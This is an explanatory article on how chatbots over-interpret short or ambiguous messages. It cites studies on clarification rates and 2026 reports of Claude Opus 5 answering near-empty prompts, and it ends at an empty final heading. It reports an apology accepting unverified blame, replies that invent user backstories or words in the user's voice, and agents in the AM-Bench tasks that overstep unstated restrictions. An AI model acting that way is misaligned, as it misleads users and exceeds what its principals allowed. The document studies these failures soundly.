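# How chatbots over-interpret short or ambiguous messages

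## What a chatbot has to go on when a message is short

A chatbot is a program that answers messages written in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. People write to them much as they would text a friend, with a single word, half a sentence, or a question missing its subject. Such a message is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something the answer depends on. The chatbot usually replies anyway, and has to fill the gap to do so. Over-interpretation is treating something about the user or the request as settled when the available evidence does not settle it.

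Suppose someone opens a new chat and sends only the word "resigned". One chatbot defines the word as accepting something unpleasant that one cannot change. Another offers sympathy, because leaving a job can be very hard. A third replies that after so many months of trouble with the user's manager, this was the right decision. Only the third reply describes events that the user never mentioned and that the word itself doesn't imply.

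The dictionary reply is a silent guess, because it answers one reading of an unclear message without mentioning that others exist. Opening with "Taking this as a question about the word" would have made it a stated assumption. Asking whether the user wanted a definition or had some news would have been a clarifying question. The sympathetic reply contains an assumed emotion, a feeling or emotional need attributed to the user without adequate evidence. The reply about the manager contains an invented backstory, a claim about the user's life, history or present situation with no basis in anything the model received. One reply can combine several of these. The sympathetic reply also includes a silent guess that the user has left a job, and the reply about the manager builds on the same guess. The distinction still matters because an invented backstory can be correct only by luck, while a silent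 guess may well be correct and harmless.

"Guess" and "assume" are shorthand for patterns in a model's output and imply nothing about whether it has a mind. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026), a study of why models over-reassure users, says the same about its use of "assumptions".

### What the model receives

Everything a model can know about a particular user comes from the conversation's input. This begins with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer or from the operator, the business that has built a product on the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, notes that operators often aren't following the conversation live and that users may be unable to see the operator's instructions. After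 the system prompt come the earlier turns of the chat, any documents or search results, and the new message. Some products also supply memory, which is information about the user kept from earlier conversations.

Memory is the least predictable of these. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) point out in *Chatbot apologies* that within one chat, the input includes the earlier exchange as well as the latest message, but that with many chatbots nothing carried over once the user closed the window. Better versions could draw on past chats, and users might not know which kind they had. That uncertainty probably makes the problem worse, because users who believe the chatbot remembers an earlier chat will leave out what they said in it.

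In a new chat with no memory and a general-purpose system prompt, the model's only evidence about the person who typed "resigned" is that one word. A colleague hearing it across a desk would have far more. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) compared media by what they let two people share. People talking face to face share their surroundings, can see and hear each other, and can respond in the middle of a sentence. People typing to each other over linked keyboards, the nearest thing in 1991 to a chatbot window, keep the order of turns and a written record, but they don't share a room, see each other's faces or hear each other's tone of voice. Email is harder to understand because the reader has to imagine a suitable context for both the sender and the message.

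Someone reading an email usually knows who sent it. Claude typically cannot verify what users say about themselves, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge, and a one-word message contains no such information. It also doesn't include the user's reason for writing. A crossword solver, a student of English and a person who has just resigned can all send the same word.

The rest of what the model brings comes from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the network to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, and the model picks up grammar, facts and a sense of what tends to follow what. Preference training then pushes it towards responses that human or automated raters prefer. Developers can build written principles into this stage. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution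 directly in training, both to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. Cheng and colleagues trace some of the misreading of users to training on conversations between humans. Training can teach a model what people often mean when they write "resigned", but not what this person meant.

### Why every listener has to infer

A listener still has to infer meaning beyond the literal words to be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* gives the example of "Could you close the door?", which has the form of a question about ability but almost everybody hears as a request.

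*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the standard account of how hearers work out what a speaker left unsaid. The philosopher Grice argued that conversation is normally cooperative, and that each party expects the other to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He broke this expectation into maxims, which hearers use to infer the unstated part: give as much information as the exchange needs, do not say what you believe is false or lack adequate evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. For example, a motorist beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the motorist takes that to be part of the message. Grice called such an unstated meaning an implicature.

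Grice also listed what a hearer needs to work out what a speaker implied: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the maxims themselves, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both parties have all of this available and know that they do. For "resigned", the model has at least two conventional meanings and plenty of general background knowledge. It has almost no context and no grounds for assuming that it shares any with the user. Grice allowed that even with full context, a remark may have several possible explanations, and the list of them may be open-ended. In that case, what the speaker implied is itself indeterminate.

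The maxims also apply to whoever replies. In another of Grice's examples, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a mutual friend lives. The other says, "Somewhere in the South of France." That is less than the first person needs, but the speaker lacks adequate evidence to name a town. When a message gives little information, a chatbot can likewise limit its reply to the detail the evidence supports. Magnus and colleagues doubt that chatbots have beliefs or intentions, and if they are right, a chatbot cannot follow a maxim quite as Grice's speakers do. The standard still makes sense for the text of the reply, because the user reads it and may act on it either way.

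Clark and Brennan describe what happens when the inference fails, which Grice's account covers in little detail. Two people in conversation rely on common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and know they share. They extend it through grounding, in which each looks for evidence that the other has understood, "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling over the last word. She says "have a car?" and answers only after he says "yeah". On this account, he had not succeeded in asking his question until she had checked it.

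People often speak imprecisely for good reason. Clark and Brennan describe a principle of least collaborative effort, by which the parties to a conversation try to keep their combined work low. Saying something rough and letting the other person help repair it often takes less work than composing a perfect sentence. A one-word message to a chatbot seems to be an example, and it is a reasonable way to start if the chatbot will ask a question when it needs to. But according to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), language models rarely ask what the user meant, even though they can often tell that a question is ambiguous. Users therefore often don't get the clarifying questions that make short messages safe between people.

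Users can correct some misunderstandings because they can see from the reply how the chatbot interpreted their message. A user who wanted news about a minister and gets a dictionary entry will notice the mistake at once and type a longer message. But users cannot spot a misreading when the answer would look the same under either interpretation. If a course has two application deadlines and the reply gives one date, the user cannot tell from that date that there is another deadline.

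### Accommodation and the lost $130

People also add to common ground without noticing. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, the philosopher Lewis (1979) observed that it is surprisingly hard to say something unacceptable merely by taking too much for granted. Someone who says "All Fred's children are asleep" presupposes that Fred has children. Listeners who didn't know this usually accept it and carry on with the conversation. Lewis called this accommodation. If a remark needs a presupposition that is not yet in place, it becomes part of the common ground, within certain limits and provided nobody objects. He contrasted this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls does not change the count to four.

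Magnus and colleagues describe a case in which a chatbot accepted a user's account of an earlier mistake. In October 2024, the user opened a chat with Microsoft Copilot by writing that it had answered a question wrongly the other day and that the mistake had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating such a loss can be. It offered to try to get the information right this time if the user named the topic.

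The phrase "your answer" in the user's message presupposes that Copilot gave one, and the user states outright that the answer was wrong and led to the loss. Copilot did not question any of this or indicate whether it had a record of the earlier chat. The user supplied the story, and taking people's word about their own losses is ordinary decency. It was also reasonable to infer that somebody who had lost $130 was frustrated. But the evidence left open whether Copilot was responsible. The user might have asked a different chatbot, misread a correct answer, or been testing Copilot. An apology for the loss, a plain statement that the earlier conversation was not visible (if it was not), and the same question about the topic would have given the user everything useful in the actual reply.

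It is a single exchange, and the three philosophers warn that other chatbots, or the same one on another day, will respond differently. But they think chatbots in general are prone to apologise because a user has expressed a grievance, whether or not it has any grounds. Models also often accept false presuppositions without comment. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of political questions, argues that models should not do this. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found that models that reason before answering failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of false presuppositions about health, science and general knowledge. A model has something to check a premise against in those subjects, but it usually has no way to check a claim about the user's own week, so the sensible course is to neither contradict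 the claim nor vouch for it.

Users also accommodate what a chatbot presupposes, which is more troubling. A reply that begins "After so many months of trouble with your manager" presupposes the trouble instead of asserting it. By Lewis's rule, the trouble becomes part of the conversation unless the user objects, and a user who is hurrying or skimming may not. The invented detail then stays in the earlier turns, which the model receives as input each time it replies, and it looks like something the model was told.

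### Three tests for a fair inference

If all conversation needs inference, a chatbot can go beyond the literal words of a message without over-interpreting it. The answers to three questions largely determine whether an inference is fair.

A chatbot's interpretation of a short message has to be supported by something the model received, and that evidence has to favour it over rival interpretations. If a user writes only "resigned", the model has almost no evidence for a sympathetic reply. If the user spent the previous ten minutes drafting a letter to an employer and describing sleepless nights, the same reply is well supported. Likewise, a remark about trouble with a manager isn't invented if the product's memory contains a note of it. So a reader can't tell whether a reply contains an invented backstory without knowing what the model received.

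A chatbot can present a guess about the user as a fact or as a possibility. The passer-by in Grice's example implies only that the garage may be open. Similarly, "If you have just left a job, I'm sorry" treats the departure as possible, while "I'm sorry you've left your job" treats it as fact. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Presuppositions count as statements of fact here, and they deserve more suspicion than plain assertions because they are easier to miss.

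A chatbot can consider how much harm a wrong guess would do. According to Clark and Brennan, a mistake in conversation matters more when the failure is more serious, and this has to be weighed against the effort of preventing or repairing it. If the message is just "resigned", a needless definition wastes a few seconds, misplaced condolences are awkward, and a made-up quarrel may leave the user wondering what the company has on file. But the user could be in despair, and then a brisk vocabulary lesson would be a bad mistake. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they list needless clarifying questions on simple tasks among the things that make it annoying.

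The answers have to be considered together, because weak evidence is acceptable for a tentative remark that would do no harm if wrong, but much less so for a flat statement about someone's life.

### The likeliest reading of "resigned"

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that a bare "resigned" in a new chat has a 60% chance of being a request for a definition, a 25% chance of being a question about somebody in the news, and a 15% chance of being a remark about the user's own job. Suppose also that one in five of those who had left a job did so after trouble with a manager. Askell and colleagues suggest, mainly for requests that might be harmful, that the model imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. The exercise suits this case too.

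| Reply treats the user as someone who | Right for | Wrong for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| wants a definition | 600 | 400 |
| is asking about the news | 250 | 750 |
| has left a job | 150 | 850 |
| has left a job after trouble with a manager | 30 | 970 |

The last row is 15% multiplied by 20%, or 3%. When a reply adds a specific detail without evidence, it could be true of fewer people, but it sounds better informed.

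Giving the definition is a sensible policy here. If the chatbot asked everyone what they meant, all 1,000 people would have to answer a question before getting anything. If it defined the word straight away, 400 would get something they did not want and have to write again. Defining first therefore causes less trouble overall as long as an unwanted definition is less than two and a half times as much trouble as a question (400 times 2.5 is 1,000), which is surely true of a line of dictionary text. Offering sympathy first would be wrong for 850 people, so it beats asking only if misplaced condolences are hardly more trouble than a question, which seems unlikely.

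But the same 60% does not justify telling the user, "You want to know what this word means". That would be false for 400 people in 1,000, so the chatbot would lack adequate evidence in Grice's sense. It can still act on the guess by defining "resigned", because the definition makes no claim about the user. It has too little evidence to offer the condolences or the remarks about the manager, which both make claims about the user. The chatbot can also add one line to the definition, "or did you mean something in the news, or your own job?", to show that it is guessing.

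Context would change these percentages. In a dictionary app, the 60% might be 95%. If the user had asked about a finance minister two turns earlier, the news reading would be by far the most likely, and a clarifying question would seem obtuse.

Real models can produce a spread of this kind when asked. Cheng and colleagues prompted several models to give their top three descriptions of a user, with weights. When a user asked which animal's head the Hindu god Ganesha has and said they were unsure, one small model gave 0.6 to an enthusiast trying to recall the answer, 0.3 to a curious learner and 0.1 to someone misremembering. The weights are rough. When annotators chose the best of a model's first, fifth and tenth guesses across 90 prompts, they picked the first more than 40% of the time, against 33% by chance, and the difference was statistically significant for only two of the models.

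## Choosing one meaning without telling the user

A chatbot makes a silent guess when it picks one reading of a message without telling the user, even though the context leaves others open and the right answer depends on which one the user meant. A chatbot that replies to "resigned" with only a definition has made a silent guess, though a sensible one. A Londoner who asks about trains to Paris does not mean Paris, Texas, so a chatbot that leaves out that reading is not making a silent guess.

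### A true answer to a different question

In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who asks a chatbot how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris. She means the drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas. One version of the chatbot gives the flight time from Venice, Italy, to Paris, France. Another asks which cities she means and how she plans to travel. A third answers but lists its assumptions, so that she can see what to add to her question.

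Stoica and colleagues call the flight time a wrong answer. It is wrong for this user, who is in California with a car, but it may be accurate for the Italian route. Checking a timetable would catch a false flight time, but it would not catch a silent guess about what the user meant. A stated assumption can be just as wrong, but if the answer begins with "assuming you are flying from Venice, Italy", she will notice the mistake immediately, even if she hadn't realized her question was unclear.

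Cautious wording does not do the same job. "Probably around two hours" admits some doubt about the duration and none about the city.

### Six things a question can leave open

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie of Cornell University sort unclear factual questions into six kinds.

| Kind | What the question leaves open | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | The date or period | "Who was the president?" |
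| Identity | Which of several people or things with the same name | "Who is Ben Stone?" (several unrelated characters) |
| Version | Which edition or remake of one work | "Who played Annie?" (films of 1982, 1999 and 2014) |
| Scope | How broad or detailed an answer should be | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" (a continent, a front or one battle) |
| Wording | Which meaning of the words | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" (a translation or a cultural symbol) |
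| Place | The country or region | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" (US and UK dates differ) |

The kinds can overlap, as in "Who was the president?", which leaves out both the country and the year. Su and Cardie's seventh category covers everything else, including incomplete phrasing. A message that says only "resigned" would probably belong there, because the main thing missing is any sign of what the user wants.

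*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), a study of how to detect ambiguous questions, distinguishes questions that are visibly missing information from those that only look complete. "Who won?" is plainly incomplete. "Who played Annie?" looks complete to a user who knows of only one of the three films, so that user has no reason to give the year or doubt the answer. The model's training data very likely covers all three, so the model is better placed than the user to point out the ambiguity.

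### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie studied whether models detect such gaps and whether detecting them changes the reply. They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a public collection built on real Google searches. Its annotators marked questions with several readings and rewrote each as a set of precise questions. The sample had 425 clear questions and 575 ambiguous ones. The ambiguous questions had 2,460 precise rewrites in total, or about 4.3 each.

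Su and Cardie then tested ten models on the questions. In one test, the models simply answered them. In another, they were told to judge whether each question was ambiguous. A separate model, GPT-5 nano, read the replies from the answering test and recorded whether each contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

Eight of the ten models correctly labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. But when the models were answering, their answer rates were typically above 95%, and none asked a clarifying question about more than 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. GPT-4o labelled 80% of them correctly but asked for clarification on only three of the 575 (0.5%).

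| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
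| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% |

The figures for clear questions (100% minus each model's reported accuracy on them) cast doubt on the word "knowing" in the study's title. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so answering "ambiguous" at random 70% of the time would have worked about as well. Claude Sonnet and GPT-4.1 distinguished best between ambiguous and clear questions, with a difference of about 24 percentage points between the two rates. An instruction that mentions possible ambiguity may itself encourage a model to find some. Claude Haiku's questions also had little to do with ambiguity, since it asked them in response to 5.4% of the clear questions, slightly more often than for the ambiguous ones.

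The central finding holds in a narrower form. GPT-4.1 had some ability to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, but its answers showed almost none of it. Developers couldn't fix this just by having a model ask for clarification whenever it judges a question ambiguous, because on these figures GPT-4o would also ask 62% of the people whose questions were clear.

Separate evidence suggests that a model can register a problem internally and still answer. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave models maths and code questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees. The numbers a model computes before it writes anything differed in a consistent direction between impossible and answerable questions. That direction was almost unrelated to the one behind trained refusals of harmful requests. Pushing a model's internal state either way along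 it made the model more or less likely to point out that something was wrong. This is only a parallel, because the questions were impossible rather than ambiguous, but it makes it less likely that the gap between judging and answering comes entirely from the wording of a judging prompt.

Su and Cardie also ran their tests with Wikipedia passages alongside each question, similar to what a chatbot with web search would have. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked clarifying questions even less often. Claude Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions halved to 2.4%, Claude Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and GPT-4o stopped asking altogether.

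The passages did not reliably help models detect the ambiguity either. With passages, GPT-4o's labelling accuracy fell from 80% to 62% on ambiguous questions and rose from 38% to 64% on clear ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo did the opposite, labelling more questions of both kinds as ambiguous. Su and Cardie think that models treat relevant text as a sign that the question is answerable. For example, a passage about the 1982 film contains an answer to "Who played Annie?"

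The study counts missing clarifying questions more reliably than unstated assumptions. GPT-5 nano, which labeled the replies, had no category for a stated assumption, so it would have labeled a reply that began "In the 1982 film" and named the actress as a plain answer. Its labels are also slightly inconsistent. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions, it found an answer in 99.5% of replies, a clarifying question in 0.3% and no refusals. At least 99% of replies should therefore have been labeled as answers only, but the figure was 91.7%. Differences of a point or two between models therefore mean little. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier (the text names Claude 3.5 models, while one appendix table lists Claude 4.5 ones). The questions are about facts, but people also ask chatbots about their essays, purchases and friends.

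### Newer models and everyday requests

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did count stated assumptions separately. It studied research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The study began by looking at what real users leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used one such agent for two weeks and rephrased any question that produced an unsatisfactory report. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version of the question added information missing from the first. The most common omission, in 45% of those cases, was the question's scope, such as its period, place or population.

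Wen and colleagues then stripped similar details from existing test questions and gave the stripped questions to three agents. On the most heavily stripped questions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases, depending on the test set, and stated an assumption in 8% to 33%. It did neither in the other 55% to 74%, which is close to a direct measure of how often a 2026 model guesses silently. When only the scope was missing, it asked in at most 1.7% of cases. The other two agents, smaller models trained for research, asked for clarification in at most 2% of cases, even on the most heavily stripped questions.

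One question was about nebulised tranexamic acid, an inhaled treatment for bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, one of the smaller agents wrote mostly about people coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score against the needs of the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Scores fell widely across the study, but the cited sources supported the claims about as often when the question was heavily stripped as when it was complete. They did so about half the time for this agent and about 70% of the time for GPT-5.4. A reader therefore couldn't tell from the quality of the citations that the question was missing information.

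In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports without one. Wen and colleagues suspect that the agents comment mainly on the worst gaps, where any guess is likely to be wrong. That seems right, so the comparison is not an argument against stating assumptions. A stated assumption gives the user a chance to notice a wrong guess, and a quality score does not measure that benefit.

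Newer models still answer AmbigQA questions before clarifying them. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with a simulated user that had one meaning in mind and corrected any wrong assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation, and GPT-5.4 made 0.81. Only about 31% of conversations had neither a wrong assumption nor a needless question.

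This low score follows largely from the study's design. Dutta and colleagues turned 1,142 questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading. A model that always gives the same immediate answer can normally be right for only one reading of each question, or 31% of the conversations. So the result confirms that these models pick a reading and answer without asking. It doesn't show how often they misread real people, who presumably mean the most common reading more often than the others.

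Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* that over half of 5,000 queries to a commercial assistant lacked critical information. Some had an unclear aim, such as "Help me work on this article", which could mean summarising or translating it. Others had a clear aim but left out a detail, such as the budget in a request for a laptop recommendation. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of the queries that lacked critical information, and larger models did not clearly ask more often.

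Unlike the question with the missing year, the laptop question doesn't have a single intended reading that the chatbot must find, so a reply can handle the missing budget by suggesting laptops at several prices. Some of the replies that contained no question were therefore probably good. The same doubt applies to RIFTS, a set of about 1,700 everyday prompts from *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025). Models of the GPT-4o generation asked the expected kind of question in only 2% of the cases that supposedly called for one. But a second model chose those cases by predicting how users would continue the chat, and they include "What causes tailbone pain?", which a short list of causes would answer well enough.

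A silent guess can do more damage when a model acts as well as talks. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the instructions for 48 computer tasks or made them vague. They ran five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees. The agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of the unclear runs in three harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth. Because the models were the same in each harness, these results suggest that how often a model asks depends partly on the harness.

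The agents rarely asked about restrictions. They completed 77.5% of tasks when the instructions left out a restriction, slightly more than with full instructions, but stayed within the intended limits in only 4.7% of runs. An agent can't follow a rule it hasn't been given, so the low figure is less a sign of carelessness than of what goes wrong when an agent assumes it may do anything the instructions don't forbid.

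Personal questions add another difficulty, because the user's words can be clear while the situation is not. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 prompts about other people's behaviour, such as a date who laughed all evening and then left without mentioning another meeting, and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. Only 9 of the 72 replies left the question open. The other 63 used words like "maybe" and "possibly" but still relied on one interpretation.

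The study was small, one researcher did the coding, and the standard was strict, since any advice that presupposed an interpretation counted as settling the question. One reply about an unpaid debt suggested a direct but gentle conversation with the friend, which seems sound whether the friend has forgotten or is avoiding the subject. The finding about hedged wording is more informative, because a user could easily mistake a few uses of "maybe" for a fair account of the alternatives.

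### People guess too

People often leave ambiguity unresolved too. In the chat logs that Shaikh and colleagues examined, models asked for or offered clarification in about 2% of their turns, and in a separate comparison set, people playing the assistant did so at about the same rate. The study's summary says that models clarify three times less often than humans, but that figure compares the models with their users, who clarified in about 6% of turns.

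People talking to human assistants, however, corrected a misunderstanding in only 3% of their turns, compared with 18% for people talking to models. Shaikh and colleagues warn that direct comparison is difficult because the conversations differed in kind. Asking few questions may be adequate when requests are clear or guesses are good, but the corrections still suggest that the chatbots often guessed wrong.

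In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) analysed 100 typed dialogues between people playing Minecraft, in which an "architect" who can see a target structure directs a "builder" who cannot. Of the 40 expressions they examined that could refer to two or more things, only one had a question from the builder nearby. In one exchange, the builder guessed what the architect meant by "the previous one" and put blocks in the wrong place. The architect replied "not the one you just placed", and the builder fixed the work and typed "like that?"

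Many of these ambiguities were harmless. When the architect says "that's perfect", it hardly matters what "that" refers to. Builders did ask when they lacked a necessary detail, such as a colour or an orientation. The 100 dialogues contain 182 clarification questions and another 218 questions that check an understanding or finished work.

The models asked about ambiguous expressions more often than the human builders had at the same points in the dialogues. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about 5 of the 16 ambiguous references to objects, while the builders had asked about none. But Madge and colleagues had told the models that they must include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, so this is weak evidence of what models do without being told to ask.

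People are also selective about when they act without asking. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people choose replies in scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Participants tended to list everything when the menu was short and they had no clue to the customer's taste, but were more inclined to ask when the menu was long. In a second experiment, with about 120 people, a friend wanted a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. When there was any uncertainty, participants rated their likelihood of asking about 20 points higher on a 100-point scale. They were slightly more likely again to ask when a mistake would have serious consequences, such as breaking down the wrong door. The scenes were imagined, but the results are consistent with the behavior of the Minecraft builders, who could quickly undo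 a misplaced block.

Given how people talk, a chatbot need not ask about every imprecise phrase. A quick guess is reasonable when the user will see a mistake at once and can fix it easily. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) concede in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that models must often settle on one meaning to be useful, though their main concern is contested terms such as "hate speech".

They also give reasons for not treating a model's choice like a person's. People put a huge range of questions to the same few systems, so any leaning towards one interpretation repeats at that scale. Users may take a polished reply as the final answer, whereas a friend's opinion would start a discussion. And courts and medical bodies usually settle what a term means through a procedure that others can challenge. A question like "Who played Annie?" doesn't need an appeals procedure, but the point about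 scale still applies. If a model always assumes the 1982 film, everyone who meant another version gets the wrong actress.

Human practice is a much weaker excuse for not disclosing a guess than for making one. The architect can watch the builder place the blocks and object within seconds, but a chatbot's user may see only an answer that would look just as sound under another reading. The builder also invites correction by asking "like that?", a habit Madge and colleagues did not see in the models they tested. A chatbot answering "Who played Annie?" could give the user much the same chance to correct it by naming the film and its year.

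## Empty, cut-off and one-word messages

Some messages contain even less than "Who played Annie?", a question that leaves out the year. A user may press Enter too early, type only "hi", or write "see below" and forget to paste the text.

An empty message or a stray punctuation mark is probably a slip. "Hi" is a complete message, and the chatbot only needs to return the greeting. A single word such as "resigned" gives a topic but no request, though a definition is a sensible default. "Summarise the attached report", sent with no report attached, is a clear request, but it has no sensible default because the chatbot has nothing to summarise. Nearly everyone who sends this will have forgotten the file or had an upload fail, so the best reply is to say that no file arrived.

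### What models reply to almost nothing

*I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* (2026), a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, gives the most detailed counts. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 (Fortune, *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Four days later, the blogger had Claude itself run 649 calls to the model through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 through Anthropic's own API, the interface programmers use to send messages directly to a model. Most of the calls had no system prompt.

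Opus 5 handled some near-empty messages well. It gave "hi" a short, normal reply and replied to two hyphens by saying the message looked empty. When the blogger sent "The quick brown fo", it said in all 12 runs that the message seemed cut off. But it often answered three hyphens with an essay, a short story or a technical specification.

| Message | Average reply, in tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) | Kind of reply |
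| --- | --- | --- |
| `hi` | 34 | Normal greeting |
| `-` | 91 | Said the message looked empty |
| `--` | 96 | Said the message looked empty |
| `***` | 254 | Wrote a document in some runs |
| `---` | 1,326 | Wrote a document in some runs |
| `##` | 1,849 | Wrote a document in some runs |

These averages are rough because the blogger made only about five calls per message. Later, ten identical calls with a message of three hyphens produced replies ranging from 17 to 4,867 tokens.

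The symbols that triggered long replies are all used to mark up plain text. In Markdown, a common formatting notation, three hyphens draw a dividing line and two hash signs begin a heading, but two hyphens do neither. The blogger concluded that Opus 5 was treating the message as part of an unfinished document. The replies to cut-off text support this. Opus 5 remarked that "The quick brown fo" was cut off, but when the blogger put "title: The Carto" under three hyphens, as at the top of a web page's source file, it continued the title.

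A system prompt could stop Opus 5 from answering three hyphens with a document. Without one, it did so in 7 to 10 runs out of 12. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant." made little difference by itself (9 of 12), but adding the model's step-by-step reasoning mode cut the figure to 1 of 12. A one-line prompt saying that the model was chatting with a user through a messaging interface reduced it to 0 of 24. Apparently the model treated three hyphens as a mistake only when something indicated that it was in a conversation.

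Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, saw something similar in sixteen open models. When given openings such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark without the chat template (the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends), the models wrote at length on all sorts of subjects. With the template, they often asked a short question instead. For example, one reply to "Let's think step by step." was "What would you like to think through step by step?" Kwon and Zou do not say how often this happened.

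The blogger also recorded a run in which Opus 5 received an empty message and wrote out its reasoning even though reasoning was switched off. It correctly concluded that the message was empty and that it should ask instead of guessing, and it had drafted a good two-sentence reply within 1,500 characters. It then wrote nearly 4,000 more characters saying that it had finished, including 27 lines that said only "Done.", before it gave the reply.

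None of these studies counted replies to a single ordinary word such as "resigned". The figures for Opus 5 are for punctuation and broken-off text, so they are weak evidence of how often a chatbot would infer a resignation from that word.

### "See the below —"

Luke Nicholls, an AI researcher and doctoral student in social psychology at the City University of New York, read on Reddit about the trick of sending a message that refers to missing text. In *What Claude saw below* (2026), Nicholls describes sending Claude Opus 5 only the words "see the below —". Claude replied, "Nothing arrived on my end: no file, no text, no image", and suggested trying again.

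Nicholls pressed retry without changing the message. This time, Claude wrote a short biography of Peter Nicholls, their late father, who co-created the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. It gave his birth and death years, the dates of the first two editions and a description of his critical style. Nicholls says that all of it was true, and that they remember telling Claude only his name and profession.

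Further retries produced mathematics, scraps of unreadable text, and a request to rewrite a story about a duck. One reply was a rejection letter from a medical journal for a study Nicholls had never carried out. Another, written as if Nicholls had typed it, said that they had been awake for 31 hours and that everything was extremely clear. Nicholls generated several hundred such replies over several days.

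The biography of Peter Nicholls is best classed as a silent guess. Its facts were correct, but nothing in the message suggested that "the below" meant a biography of him. The 31 sleepless hours are an unusual kind of invented backstory, because the model made up words for the user instead of making a claim about the user.

Nicholls used their own Claude account with memory switched on, and also got the effect from the previous model, Opus 4.8. Nicholls doesn't state the reasoning level, which matters because Opus 5 has five levels and defaults to "high", according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Other people reported mixed results in the comments on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One person got the strange behaviour about 70% of the time at low or medium reasoning, using a variant of the message. Another failed in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website with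 memory off, then succeeded through the API. A third compared accounts and thought that some could not produce the effect. These are informal reports from people using slightly different wording, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for ordinary users.

"See the below —" worked for several people on Claude's own website, where Anthropic supplies a long system prompt. This casts doubt on the blogger's reassurance that people using a normal chatbot had nothing to worry about, which was based on trying three hyphens with a one-line system prompt.

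Anthropic had not commented publicly when Nicholls wrote, and it does not appear to have published an explanation since. The revised version of *What Claude Saw Below* says that the message stopped working reliably on Opus 5 after 2 August 2026, which Nicholls suspects was due to a fix.

### Missing text, memory or a leak

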